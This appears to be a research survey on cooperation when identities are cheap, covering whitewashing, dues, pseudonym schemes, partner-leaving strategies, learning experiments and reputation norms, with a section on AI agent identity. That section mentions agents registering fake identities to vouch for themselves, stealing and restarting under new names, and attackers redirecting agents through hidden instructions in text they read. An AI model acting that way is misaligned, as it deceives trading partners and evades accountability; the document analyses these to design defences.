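Tit-for-tat cooperates with newcomers, so a player who can change names freely can defect, return under a new name and receive cooperation again, even from the partner it just cheated. A whitewasher who does this every round always earns T. With δ at 0.9, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 30 points in total by playing tit-for-tat, 14 by always defecting under one name and 50 by whitewashing every round.

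A higher δ does not help, because retaliation targets a name that is no longer in use. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) shows that free name changes also make it harder for reciprocity to get started. Whitewashers exploit tit-for-tat players every round, so tit-for-tat can spread only if more than a third of its players' pairings are with each other. Against defectors who keep their names, the threshold is about 5 percent.

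Trusting strangers only some of the time does not solve the problem. Feldman and Chuang prove that if tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers with any probability p above zero, whitewashers, who defect and return under new names, outscore them. When p is 1/2, a whitewasher averages 3 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players paired with each other average only 2.25 each, because they keep copying each other's opening moves.

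### What a new name has to cost

Suppose each new name costs C points. A whitewasher gains T − R by defecting on a tit-for-tat player, but needs another name if the game continues, which happens with probability δ. Changing names every round therefore does not pay if

C ≥ (T − R)/δ.

With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, this is about 2.2 points.

A whitewasher could save on fees by keeping each name for several rounds and accepting retaliation in between. Feldman and Chuang show that one of two simpler strategies, changing names every round or never changing, always does at least as well. A new name raises the defector's payoff for that round from P to T, so changing every round is best if the fee C is below T − P, or 4 points. If C is above 4, the defector does best to keep its name, becoming an ordinary permanent defector, which tit-for-tat can resist if δ is high enough.

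The fee for a new name has to exceed the gain from a single defection, so a fee that is high enough for small transactions may be too low for large ones.

### When everyone can see every record

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation is possible when players can change names freely but information is otherwise perfect. In their model, players meet in random pairs and can see the full record of every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average.

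If both players cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, each earns 0. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting therefore raises a player's score by 1 point whatever its partner does, and a partner's defection always lowers it by 2.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and defect for one round against anyone who has just broken the rules. A defector gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round if still there, so when nobody slips, this strategy works if α is at most 1/2. If α is below 0.3 and players slip at a rate ε below 10 percent, they still average at least 1 − 2ε points.

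When anyone can take a new name, a defector can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. If all players defected forever after any defection, a new name would offer no protection. This threat can sustain full cooperation but, as with Kandori's contagion strategy, a single slip or malicious player ends the cooperation. Friedman and Resnick suspect that somebody on the Internet would bring such a system down for fun. A temporary punishment, like Ellison's amnesty, fails in a large population where slips are frequent.

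One solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects, without hurting the veteran's record. In all other pairings, players in good standing cooperate. Anyone who breaks these rules has to start again as a newcomer.

Let q be the fraction of rounds in which veterans collect dues. A player who breaks the rules gains 1 point now and, with probability 1 − α, is still there in the next round as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues in that round, there are two possibilities:

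- With probability 1 − α it meets a veteran, whose defection costs it 2 points.
- With probability α it meets another newcomer, and misses the extra point it would have earned as a veteran by collecting dues.

In a large population without slips, the expected loss equals the gain when

(1 − α)q[2(1 − α) + α] = 1, so q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Each time a veteran collects dues, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. The probability that a player is a veteran facing a newcomer is α(1 − α), so the average payoff is 1 − α(1 − α)q, which simplifies to 1 − α/(2 − α).

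| Players replaced each round (α) | Expected stay | Rounds in which veterans collect dues | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 rounds | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 rounds | 58% | 0.947 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 76% | 0.857 |

Under the system, each player loses a little more than half a point during its whole stay. This loss is small for players who stay a long time but substantial for those who leave after a few rounds.

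Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better if α is below 0.3, slips are rare but possible, and the population is large enough. Veterans must earn more than newcomers, or players would defect and return under a new name. The most efficient way to create this difference is for veterans to defect on newcomers, because the veteran gains half of what the newcomer loses. Having newcomers start with low-stakes games is less efficient, because nobody gains what the newcomers give up.

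Collecting dues only after a round with unusually many defections would deter almost nobody in a large population, because one more defection hardly changes the likely total. The same problem arises with permanent defectors among anonymous strangers.

Dues take various forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. When people go online to trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation has to send a card first.

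### Who pays for each remedy

Distrust of strangers can do much more harm than these dues, depending on how it affects players' records. In another model, by Feldman and Chuang, one player in each pair can help the other. Reciprocators help anyone who is known to have helped last time, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers never help, and always look like strangers. When good and bad records are equally common at the start, reciprocators can drive out whitewashers only if p is below 1/2.

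After the whitewashers have gone, the reciprocators earn a fraction p of what full cooperation would bring, which is less than half. The loss is large because a player who refuses to help a stranger gets a bad record, and others then refuse to help that player. Under Friedman and Resnick's rules, by contrast, veterans who collect dues keep their good records.

An entry fee charges newcomers money instead of dues. The operator can return the money to the players, but those who leave early may not recover what they paid. Differences in wealth are a bigger problem. In an example based on Friedman and Resnick's, α is 0.1, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points. A dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 points to a rich one. The fee must be at least $111 to deter the rich player from defecting and returning, but the poor player would pay at most $10.

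Friedman and Resnick therefore propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one of these pseudonyms for each arena, such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. People can still use ordinary names, but others will defect against anyone who does. Using the permanent pseudonym commits a person to not starting again under a new name, so others can trust even a newcomer who has one. This makes almost full cooperation possible without dues.

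The pseudonym can stay secret even from the intermediary:

1. The player creates a pseudonym, disguises it mathematically and sends it with a request signed in their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has no pseudonym for the arena yet, then signs the disguised version without seeing what it contains.
3. The player removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the pseudonym.

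The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one, though it might guess if the player starts using it immediately. People can still cheat by using somebody else's real identity to get a second pseudonym. In a larger arena, a bad record follows people to more places, but others can also connect activities that those people would rather keep separate.

| Remedy | Why a new name does not pay | Who bears the cost |
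|---|---|---|
| Distrust or dues | Newcomers get worse treatment | Honest newcomers |
| Entry fee | Each name costs money | People with little money or a short stay |
| One pseudonym per arena | Others do not trust replaceable names | Everyone has to prove their identity to an intermediary, which excludes those who cannot |

### What people do when they can hide

Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, tested how people behave when they can hide their identity. Participants played in groups of four and were paired at random each round, with a 95 percent chance of another round. Mutual cooperation earned 25 points, mutual defection 10 and defecting on a cooperator 30. In some groups, participants could hide their identification number before a round. Their partner then saw only that they were anonymous, and their move left no record.

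| Who could see a participant's record | Hiding rate when free | Hiding rate with a 2-point fee | Drop in cooperation when hiding was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past partners | 39.5% | 3.3% | 31.9 percentage points |
| The whole group | 30.0% | 2.9% | 18.6 percentage points |

The last column compares these groups with others in which nobody could hide. With the fee, cooperation was statistically similar in both. Participants who hid cooperated in only 5 to 13 percent of rounds.

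The fee worked even though it was smaller than the gain from defection. A participant who paid to hide and then defected on a cooperator still earned 28 points, compared with 25 for cooperating. Kamei suggests that paying to hide may have strongly signaled bad intentions, which would make partners more likely to defect. A whitewasher would not send this signal, because it looks like an honest newcomer. The experiment may therefore overstate how well a small fee works against whitewashing.

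### Cheap copies and multiple accounts

AI agents make the problem worse because they are easy to copy. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an operator can duplicate a model or an access key without limit, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds that AIs can also split, merge and vanish. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Preventing whitewashing mainly requires thin identity, since the same operator can return with different software.

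An operator can also use many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers extra identities and has them vouch for one another, so that it appears to have many satisfied customers. It recommends tying each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

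*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an open registry where this is already a problem. The registry is based on ERC-8004, a standard for listing and reviewing AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that no single party controls). It received 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between its launch on 29 January 2026 and 13 May. Only 3 to 15 percent of these, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and listed a service.

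On Ethereum, one of the three, 1 percent of wallets (blockchain accounts) held 58.5 percent of the registered agents. This does not prove that a few operators ran them all, because some platforms register agents for other people. One platform transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

The reviews give stronger evidence of multiple accounts. Owners may not review their own agents, but they can evade this rule with a new wallet. The median cost of a review was less than 6 cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their wallets had received their first funds from a common source. This suggests common control but does not prove it, since one source can fund unrelated people. These findings concern fake reviews, but an operator who can get a new wallet so easily can also abandon an agent with a bad record and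 register another.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) explains why a lasting name is not enough. ERC-8004 provides a "protocol identity", a permanent entry in the registry, but not an "economic identity" tied to someone others can hold responsible. The paper models an agent that handles v dollars of business per round and earns a fee of f per dollar. The agent can instead steal a share θ of the money and restart at a cost of K.

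The market may also require a stake, a deposit of κ per dollar of business that the agent loses if it steals. If each dollar of stake costs an honest agent a per round, stealing pays more than honest work in the current round when

[θ − f − κ(1 − a)]v > K.

Suppose an agent can either steal half the money it handles or earn a 5 percent fee for honest work. It has no stake to lose and can return under a new name for $90. Stealing then pays more in the current round if the agent handles over $200. This calculation leaves out the cost of doing good work, which makes stealing more tempting.

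An agent that steals also loses future business. A better reputation gives it more business to lose but also more money to steal, and Gatta and colleagues identify conditions under which the temptation to steal grows with reputation. A fixed restart cost is therefore a weaker deterrent for agents that handle a lot of money. A stake grows with the amount handled, but honest agents have to tie up capital to provide it.

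### What agent identifiers certify

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's identity today is often just a client ID, which does not distinguish it from ordinary software. Newer schemes certify the operator, the running instance or the model.

Operator identifiers are the most direct defence against whitewashing. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposal to certify the organisation behind an agent. The proposal comes from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers. The same owners could still return with a new company. Arbel and colleagues go further and propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans own. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate.

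Other schemes certify less about the operator. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, explains that some cloud-based agents now sign their traffic, which lets a service check who runs them. But agents that work through a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. The draft specification in Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* links an agent to a domain name, a cryptographic key and a public log. Partners can then confirm that they are dealing with the same name as before, but not that the owner of a new name is new to the market. ERC-8004 entries are also transferable, so a defector could buy an agent with a good record.

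Instance identifiers show which running copy of an agent took an action. SPIFFE, already in commercial use, issues short-lived certificates to running programs after checking details such as the software image. Otsuka and colleagues note that this authenticates the container but not the model or instructions inside it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an ID for each instance, which could include safety certifications and link any sub-agents to the agent that created them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would also give every copy its own ID.

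These IDs make it easier to trace harm, but they do not stop an operator from starting a new instance. They can also make every short-lived agent a newcomer. Others cannot punish an agent in later rounds if it exists for only one task, so even a permanent name would not deter it. To discourage defection, its record would have to count for or against its operator.

Model identifiers address the opposite of whitewashing, where an operator replaces the model but keeps the name. The agent's record may then be a poor guide to how it will behave. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an ID calculated from the agent's configuration, including its model, so changing the model also changes the ID. But honest operators would become newcomers whenever they upgraded, and defectors could pass off a change of name as an upgrade.

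*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, avoids this choice by separately identifying the provider, model, instance and delegator (whoever the agent acts for). In principle, a record could then stay with the provider or delegator, and partners could still see that the model had changed. But even a correctly identified agent can misbehave. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes an agent's goals after it has proved its identity by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

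How much to identify AI agents is still an open question. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents and what identification would mean for the people the agents act for. Friedman and Resnick faced the same tension between accountability and privacy when they considered how large an arena should be.

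Markets that cannot identify operators can still rely on distrust of strangers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating a provider through chains of past payments that connect it to a buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20 percent of those buyers' total spending. A defector who returns under a new name has no payment history, but neither does an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers are still distrusted too.

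## Can the freedom to leave a partner replace knowledge of its past?

Whitewashers benefit because they can escape a bad record. A market could do without records and let players leave bad partners instead. A player using out-for-tat stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. It needs to see only what its current partner does, not the partner's name or past record.

### Why leaving alone does not deter defection

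*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a large population in which players form random pairs and either player can end a partnership after any round. Players without a partner then form new random pairs, knowing nothing about their new partner's past.

If everyone cooperates with a new partner and leaves after a defection, a player who defects and leaves in every round earns 5 points per round, while the others earn 3 with each other. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that a population in which everyone starts by cooperating is never in equilibrium, however patient the players are. This rules out a population of tit-for-tat players, because a defector can leave before its partner retaliates.

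A punishment harsher than a break-up would not help because, as Berker and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, the partner would leave to avoid it. The threat of leaving therefore deters defection only if a new partnership is worth less than the old one. Berker and Conitzer consider the problem especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to hide their identity more easily than people can.

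### Making a new partnership costly

One solution is for both players in every new partnership to defect for the first few rounds and then cooperate for as long as the partnership lasts. Either player leaves if the other departs from this plan. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call the opening rounds "trust-building", and Berker and Conitzer call them a "hazing" period.

Let δ be the chance that a partnership survives to the next round if neither player ends it, and let h be the number of opening rounds. A player who defects later gains T − R, but then has to go through the opening rounds again, earning P instead of R in each. Defection does not pay if

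(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δʰ) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs, one opening round is never enough to deter defection, because a defector gains 2 points and loses only 2δ by repeating the round. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62. If δ is 1/2 or less, no opening period is long enough.

| Expected length of a partnership | Average payoff with two opening rounds | Loss compared with full cooperation |
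|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 1.89 | 37% |
| 10 rounds | 2.62 | 13% |
| 100 rounds | 2.96 | 1% |

Unlike the dues that veterans receive from newcomers, this loss benefits nobody. Players suffer it again whenever they lose a partner, even if they did nothing wrong.

Partial cooperation can reduce the points lost in the opening period. In an example from Berker and Conitzer, each player earns 8 points from full cooperation, 5 from partial cooperation and 4 from mutual defection, and a player who defects on a full cooperator gains an extra 6. Compared with full cooperation, two rounds of mutual defection would lose each player 8 points. One round of mutual defection and one of partial cooperation would lose 7, which is still enough to deter defection. Finding the sequence that loses the fewest points is computationally hard in general, but Berker and Conitzer's algorithms were efficient in practice.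 *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) extends the analysis to games in which the two players may need different amounts of hazing, as a buyer and a seller might.

The players must also agree on how long the opening period lasts. If one expects two rounds of defection and the other three, the first cooperates in round 3 while the second defects, and they separate. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) examines which plans a population would settle on if successful ones spread. In its model, each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, repeats the last one indefinitely, and starts again whenever its partner's move differs from its own.

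With the standard payoffs and sequences of seven moves, 17 of the 128 possible sequences are stable. The best of these starts with two defections, but in simulations from 100,000 random starting points, the sequences that attracted the most populations started with longer periods of defection. Populations can therefore evolve to start cooperating later than necessary.

### Other reasons to keep a partner

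Differences between players' strategies can also put a player who leaves at a disadvantage. In one of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's examples, T is 60, R is 55, P is 0 and S is −1, and about 90 percent of partnerships can continue after each round. Almost nine in ten players cooperate immediately. The rest defect in the first round and then cooperate with anyone who also defected.

Players in this population have a reason to keep a partner of their own type, because a new partner might be of the other type, and that partnership would end at once. Both types average about 54 points a round, compared with about 50 if everyone began with one round of defection.

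A delay in finding a new partner can have the same effect. With the standard payoffs, a cooperator who waits a round and earns nothing loses 3 points. Very patient players have no reason to defect if they expect to wait more than two thirds of a round, so they can cooperate from the start. An operator could impose such a delay, but it would also penalise the partner who had been cheated.

Even a little information about the past means players lose less when they start again with a new partner. In *Voluntarily separable repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with reference letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2012), partners can give each other a letter showing that they had reached the cooperative phase. They are willing to do this even when it lowers their own payoff somewhat, and the letters shorten the opening period with the next partner.

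### Learning to choose partners when past moves are public

The first experiments with learning agents gave them far more information. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) trained Q-learners that could see every other agent's last move and chose a partner in each round. The payoffs were standard except that T was 4.

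At first the agents learned to defect. Then they learned to choose partners who had cooperated, mostly to exploit them. Because cooperators were chosen more often, cooperation became worthwhile for some agents. Agents also began to retaliate against exploiters. After about 15,000 episodes (blocks of play between learning updates), most agents cooperated and used something like tit-for-tat. Agents in randomly matched pairs learned only to defect.

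In 2024, Leung and Turrini showed that it was enough for agents to be able to leave a partner and receive a random replacement, without choosing a particular one. These agents learned tit-for-tat together with out-for-tat, but they could see what a new partner had done in its last game. In both experiments, tit-for-tat could mean copying a move the partner had made against another agent.

### Learning without information about strangers

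In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed this information. They trained 20 Q-learners with the standard payoffs in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, either partner could leave, and agents without a partner formed new random pairs. Agents knew nothing about a new partner, but they could learn one rule for the first round together and another for later rounds.

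| Episodes | First round with a partner | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Agents learn to defect, then either stay or leave only cooperators | Some agents move towards defection |
| 100–10,000 | Defection continues | Defection increases, and agents leave either defectors or everyone |
| 10,000–100,000 | Defection continues | Out-for-tat becomes the most common rule for leaving |
| 100,000–1 million | Defection continues | Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat replace permanent defection |
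| After 1 million | Most agents defect, then stay | Cooperation stabilises |

Agents learned to stay after the first round because a new partner would almost certainly defect too. By staying, they could respond to what their partner had done. Cooperation reached about 75 percent by 5 million episodes and then levelled off. Agents matched at random instead quickly learned to defect.

One opening defection was enough to deter defection among these learners, although it would not be enough if everyone followed the same plan. Because the agents differed, one that left a cooperative partner risked more than one bad round before it found another cooperative one. Variety has the same advantage in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's mixed populations.

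When Russell and colleagues also let agents learn a separate rule for the second round, most learned to defect in the first two rounds and cooperate from the third. Cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes. The extra flexibility made it harder for agents to learn which relationships would benefit them.

An agent that defects once and keeps its partner throughout an episode loses only 5 percent of its rounds to mutual defection. The rest of the shortfall from full cooperation has other causes, including frequent changes of partner. Even late in training, about a quarter of the agents switched partners after a typical round.

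Learning was also very slow. A million episodes amount to 20 million rounds per agent, far more than an agent could practically learn from in a real market. Developers could train agents in simulation or write the rule by hand, but agents from different developers would then need compatible opening periods.

### Why learners need a varied population

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) works out when agents learn to cooperate under out-for-tat. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after every episode, and cannot respond to its partner's moves. The rule for leaving is fixed in advance, so agents learn only how often to cooperate.

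An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. A partner who has just cooperated is more likely than average to do so again. Averaged over all possible partners, cooperating raises the chance that the agent's next partner cooperates by exactly V, the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. In an episode of two rounds, agents therefore learn to cooperate more if

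bV > 2c,

where b is what an agent gains from a partner's cooperation and c is what it gives up by cooperating itself. If all agents cooperate equally often, V is zero. A new partner is then exactly as good as the old one, so leaving punishes nobody.

Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. Always staying and always switching both lead to defection, because neither helps cooperators find each other. In two-round episodes, staying only after mutual defection works as well as out-for-tat, because it keeps defectors together and gives them fewer chances to exploit cooperators.

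In simulations with 1,000 learning agents, out-for-tat led some to cooperate and others to defect. Agents that started out identical could also split this way if the learning rate was high enough, because chance differences in experience then made them diverge.

### What one observer adds

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents need to know when they choose partners by name. Each of 30 learners chose a partner in every round, and the chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs matched those of Anastassacos and colleagues. When agents knew only what each of the others had last done to them, mutual cooperation stayed below 20 percent. It rose above 40 percent when the chosen agents also used each game to learn whom to choose, but did not become the norm.

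The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. Mutual cooperation rose above 90 percent after about 17,000 episodes. With observers, agents chose an average of 4.3 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own experience. Relying on so few had left them exposed if a familiar partner changed its strategy.

Agents did not need information about everyone either. In a separate test without observers, they used public information with a fixed probability and otherwise relied on their own experience. Mutual cooperation reached about 85 percent when this probability was 30 percent. When the probability was 80 percent, agents cooperated as much as they did with full public information.

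Larger populations needed more observation. With 50 agents and one observer per game, mutual cooperation fell to about 85 percent, and a second observer brought it back above 90 percent. With one observer, an agent sees any particular other agent play a third party about once every 14 rounds in a population of 30, but only once every 24 rounds in a population of 50. An agent's information is therefore more likely to be out of date in the larger population.

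The failure of direct experience here is consistent with its success in *Defection at First Sight* because the rules were different. Leung and colleagues' agents could not refuse an exploiter who chose them, and they could not learn an opening period because they had no separate rule for strangers. Being able to leave a partner can partly replace knowledge of its past, but letting agents choose their partners may help exploiters as much as cooperators.

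Observation also requires lasting names, but names can reduce cooperation if agents know little else about each other. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that chose their partners. When agents saw only a partner's last move, also knowing its identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 percent. Agents could use identities to exploit unconditional cooperators and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw a record of five or ten moves, mutual cooperation stayed above 50 percent, and identity no longer had a statistically significant effect.

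Son and colleagues also tested agents that could not choose partners and met only their neighbours in a network. Agents cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours. In one type of network, mutual defection never exceeded 60 percent when the average path between two agents was longer than three links, but often exceeded 80 percent when it was shorter than 2.5. Limiting the number of possible partners can therefore partly replace partner choice.

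### What a mistake does to out-for-tat

A player using out-for-tat leaves its partner after an accidental defection just as it would after a deliberate one. This prevents the cycles of retaliation that trap tit-for-tat players, but it ends a good partnership and sends both players back to the opening rounds.

The next table assumes two opening rounds, plenty of other partners who follow the same plan, and partnerships that end only when a player leaves. For comparison, the last column shows the payoff when two players stay together and use generous tit-for-tat with the largest safe amount of forgiveness.

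| Slip rate | Rounds from the start of cooperation to the break-up | Average payoff with out-for-tat | Average payoff with generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2.91 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 10 | 2.65 | 2.84 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.45 | 2.67 |

Out-for-tat does better than ordinary tit-for-tat, which averages 2.25 at any slip rate, but forgiving a partner loses fewer points than replacing one. Players can also combine the two approaches. A patient player loses 4 points by repeating two opening rounds and gains 2 by defecting, so players can safely forgive almost half of all defections when slips are rare. At a slip rate of 1 percent, forgiving that many raises the average to about 2.95.

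Misperception harms out-for-tat no more than a slip does. If a player misreads cooperation as defection and leaves, the two never have to agree on who was at fault. When players misperceive 1 percent of observations and never slip, out-for-tat players average about 2.92 points, while two contrite tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

Cooperation becomes impossible if partnerships break up too often. Russell and colleagues analysed partnerships that restart by accident with probability ε in each round, even when the players agree. Cooperation can be stable only if ε is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. Close to this limit, the opening period has to be so long that players hardly ever cooperate.

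The learning experiments provide little evidence about errors. The agents made mistakes only when exploring. When Leung and colleagues raised the exploration rate from 1 to 5 percent, mutual cooperation stayed below 80 percent. But their observers always recorded moves correctly, and *Defection at First Sight* leaves robustness to errors an open question.

### When some players always defect

Out-for-tat copes better with permanent defectors than contagion does, because cooperators can keep each other as partners. But defectors accumulate among the players who are looking for a partner.

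Suppose 10 percent of a large population always defects. The rest cooperate immediately and leave anyone who defects, and mistakes end 2 percent of cooperative partnerships in each round. Most cooperators are in lasting partnerships, so about two thirds of the players looking for a partner are defectors. A cooperator whose partnership ends meets two defectors on average before finding another cooperator, and loses about 6 points in the process.

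This makes an opening period unnecessary, because the risk of meeting defectors is enough to deter cooperators from defecting. Cooperators average about 2.9 points a round and defectors about 2.4. But defectors earn more than cooperators when they make up less than about 4 percent of the population, so they will never disappear completely if players copy whatever earns the most.

The learning experiments did not include agents designed to defect permanently. Every agent learned from its payoffs, so defectors could change their behaviour when others avoided them. Permanent defectors could matter even when players have some information about each other. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied players who see a few of a partner's past moves. They found that a small share of players committed to fixed strategies destabilises the mechanisms earlier researchers had proposed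 for sustaining cooperation, although another combination of strategies can still sustain it.

Like a fixed fee for a new name, a fixed opening period is too weak a deterrent when more is at stake. Repeating two opening rounds loses a player at most 4 points, which cannot deter a defection that gains 10. Deterring it would take at least six opening rounds, and honest players would have to go through them with every new partner.

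## Can reputation do what direct reciprocity cannot?

A player who leaves a bad partner protects itself but doesn't warn anyone else. Under indirect reciprocity, players treat a partner according to how that partner has treated others, so a defector can face retaliation from players it has never met. Indirect reciprocity could therefore support cooperation between strangers who will never meet again, but it requires lasting names and a rule for judging what others have done.

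### Image scoring

Researchers usually study these rules in the donation game. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping counts as cooperation and refusing as defection.

The simplest rule is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, a player's score rises by one point whenever it helps and falls by one whenever it refuses. Others help only players with a positive score.

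How widely must records be known? Suppose donors know a recipient's record with probability q, and help anyone they do not know to be a defector. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who helps earns b − c. A permanent defector pays nothing and receives help only from donors who do not know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

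If the benefit is five times the cost, indirect reciprocity works only if donors know a recipient's record with a probability q of more than 20 percent. Tit-for-tat, a form of direct reciprocity, deters permanent defection under almost the same condition, with q replaced by the continuation probability δ, the chance that the same two players will meet again.

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested image scoring on eight groups of ten Swiss students. Giving cost a student 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. The students used pseudonyms, and donors saw all of a recipient's earlier choices. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) cites the experiment as part of the evidence that people with good reputations are more likely to receive help.

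### Why punishing a defector looks like defection

Suppose B refuses to help a known defector. B's own score falls, so the next donor may refuse to help B. If donors judge players by their last act, refusing saves B the cost of helping, c, but loses B an average of qb in future help, whoever the recipient was. If qb is greater than c, B therefore does better to help everyone, which leaves defectors unpunished, and if qb is less than c, to refuse everyone.

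Players therefore have no reason to distinguish between good and bad recipients unless helping and refusing are worth exactly the same to them, as Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*. Donors can make the two equal by helping known refusers with probability 1 − c/(qb), which is 80 percent if b is five times c and everyone sees everything (q = 1). This rule is the equivalent of generous tit-for-tat. Players neither gain nor lose by departing from it, so they have little reason to follow it.

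Image scoring also spreads mistakes. A player who refuses by accident will, on average, be a recipient about once before it is next a donor, and the donor it meets will refuse to help it. One refusal therefore leads to about one more. The same happens when anonymous players copy a stranger's last move. If everyone sees every act and never forgives, even rare errors eventually reduce helping to half of all encounters.

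### Judging a refusal by its target

Robert Sugden's idea of standing, which also underlies contrite tit-for-tat, solves this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Under a norm called simple standing, a donor gets a bad reputation only by refusing to help a recipient with a good one. B can now refuse a defector and still receive help from the next donor. If B refuses a good player by mistake, others can refuse B without harming their own reputations, and B regains a good reputation by helping someone.

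Image scoring is a first-order norm because the donor's new reputation depends only on the act. Simple standing is second-order because the donor's new reputation also depends on the recipient's reputation. Under third-order norms, it depends on the donor's earlier reputation as well.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the third-order norms in which a reputation is either good or bad. Each norm assigns the donor a new reputation in eight cases, one for each combination of the donor's current reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act. A strategy combines a norm with a rule for when to help, which depends on both reputations, so there are 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now called the "leading eight", sustain cooperation and keep defectors out.

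The leading eight norms share five verdicts. Helping a good recipient always earns a good reputation and refusing one always earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's previous reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The norms differ only in the other three verdicts, which all concern bad recipients. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derived all the stable norms of this kind mathematically. They recovered the leading eight and extended the analysis to several types of error.

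### What happens when opinions differ

These results assume public assessment, meaning that everyone always agrees on each player's reputation. If an observer misreads an act, everyone adopts the same wrong judgment, and the player can repair its reputation as it would after a real mistake.

Private assessment is far more fragile. Suppose A, B and C all think well of one another until A misreads something B did and decides that B is bad. A refuses to help B and considers this justified, but C still thinks B is good and so decides that A is bad for refusing. When C then refuses to help A, anyone who still thinks well of A will think worse of C. Contrite tit-for-tat also fails when a misread action leaves players disagreeing about whether a refusal was justified.

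The damage is worst under stern judging, one of the leading eight. It gives a donor a good reputation for helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. The verdict therefore depends on whether the observer and the donor agree about the recipient. Suppose players think well of a fraction p of the others, hold independent opinions and misread acts with probability ε. Two players agree about a third with probability p² + (1 − p)², so p must satisfy

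p = ε + (1 − 2ε)[p² + (1 − p)²].

For any ε between 0 and 1/2, the only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 1/2, so even rare errors eventually make reputations as uninformative as coin tosses.

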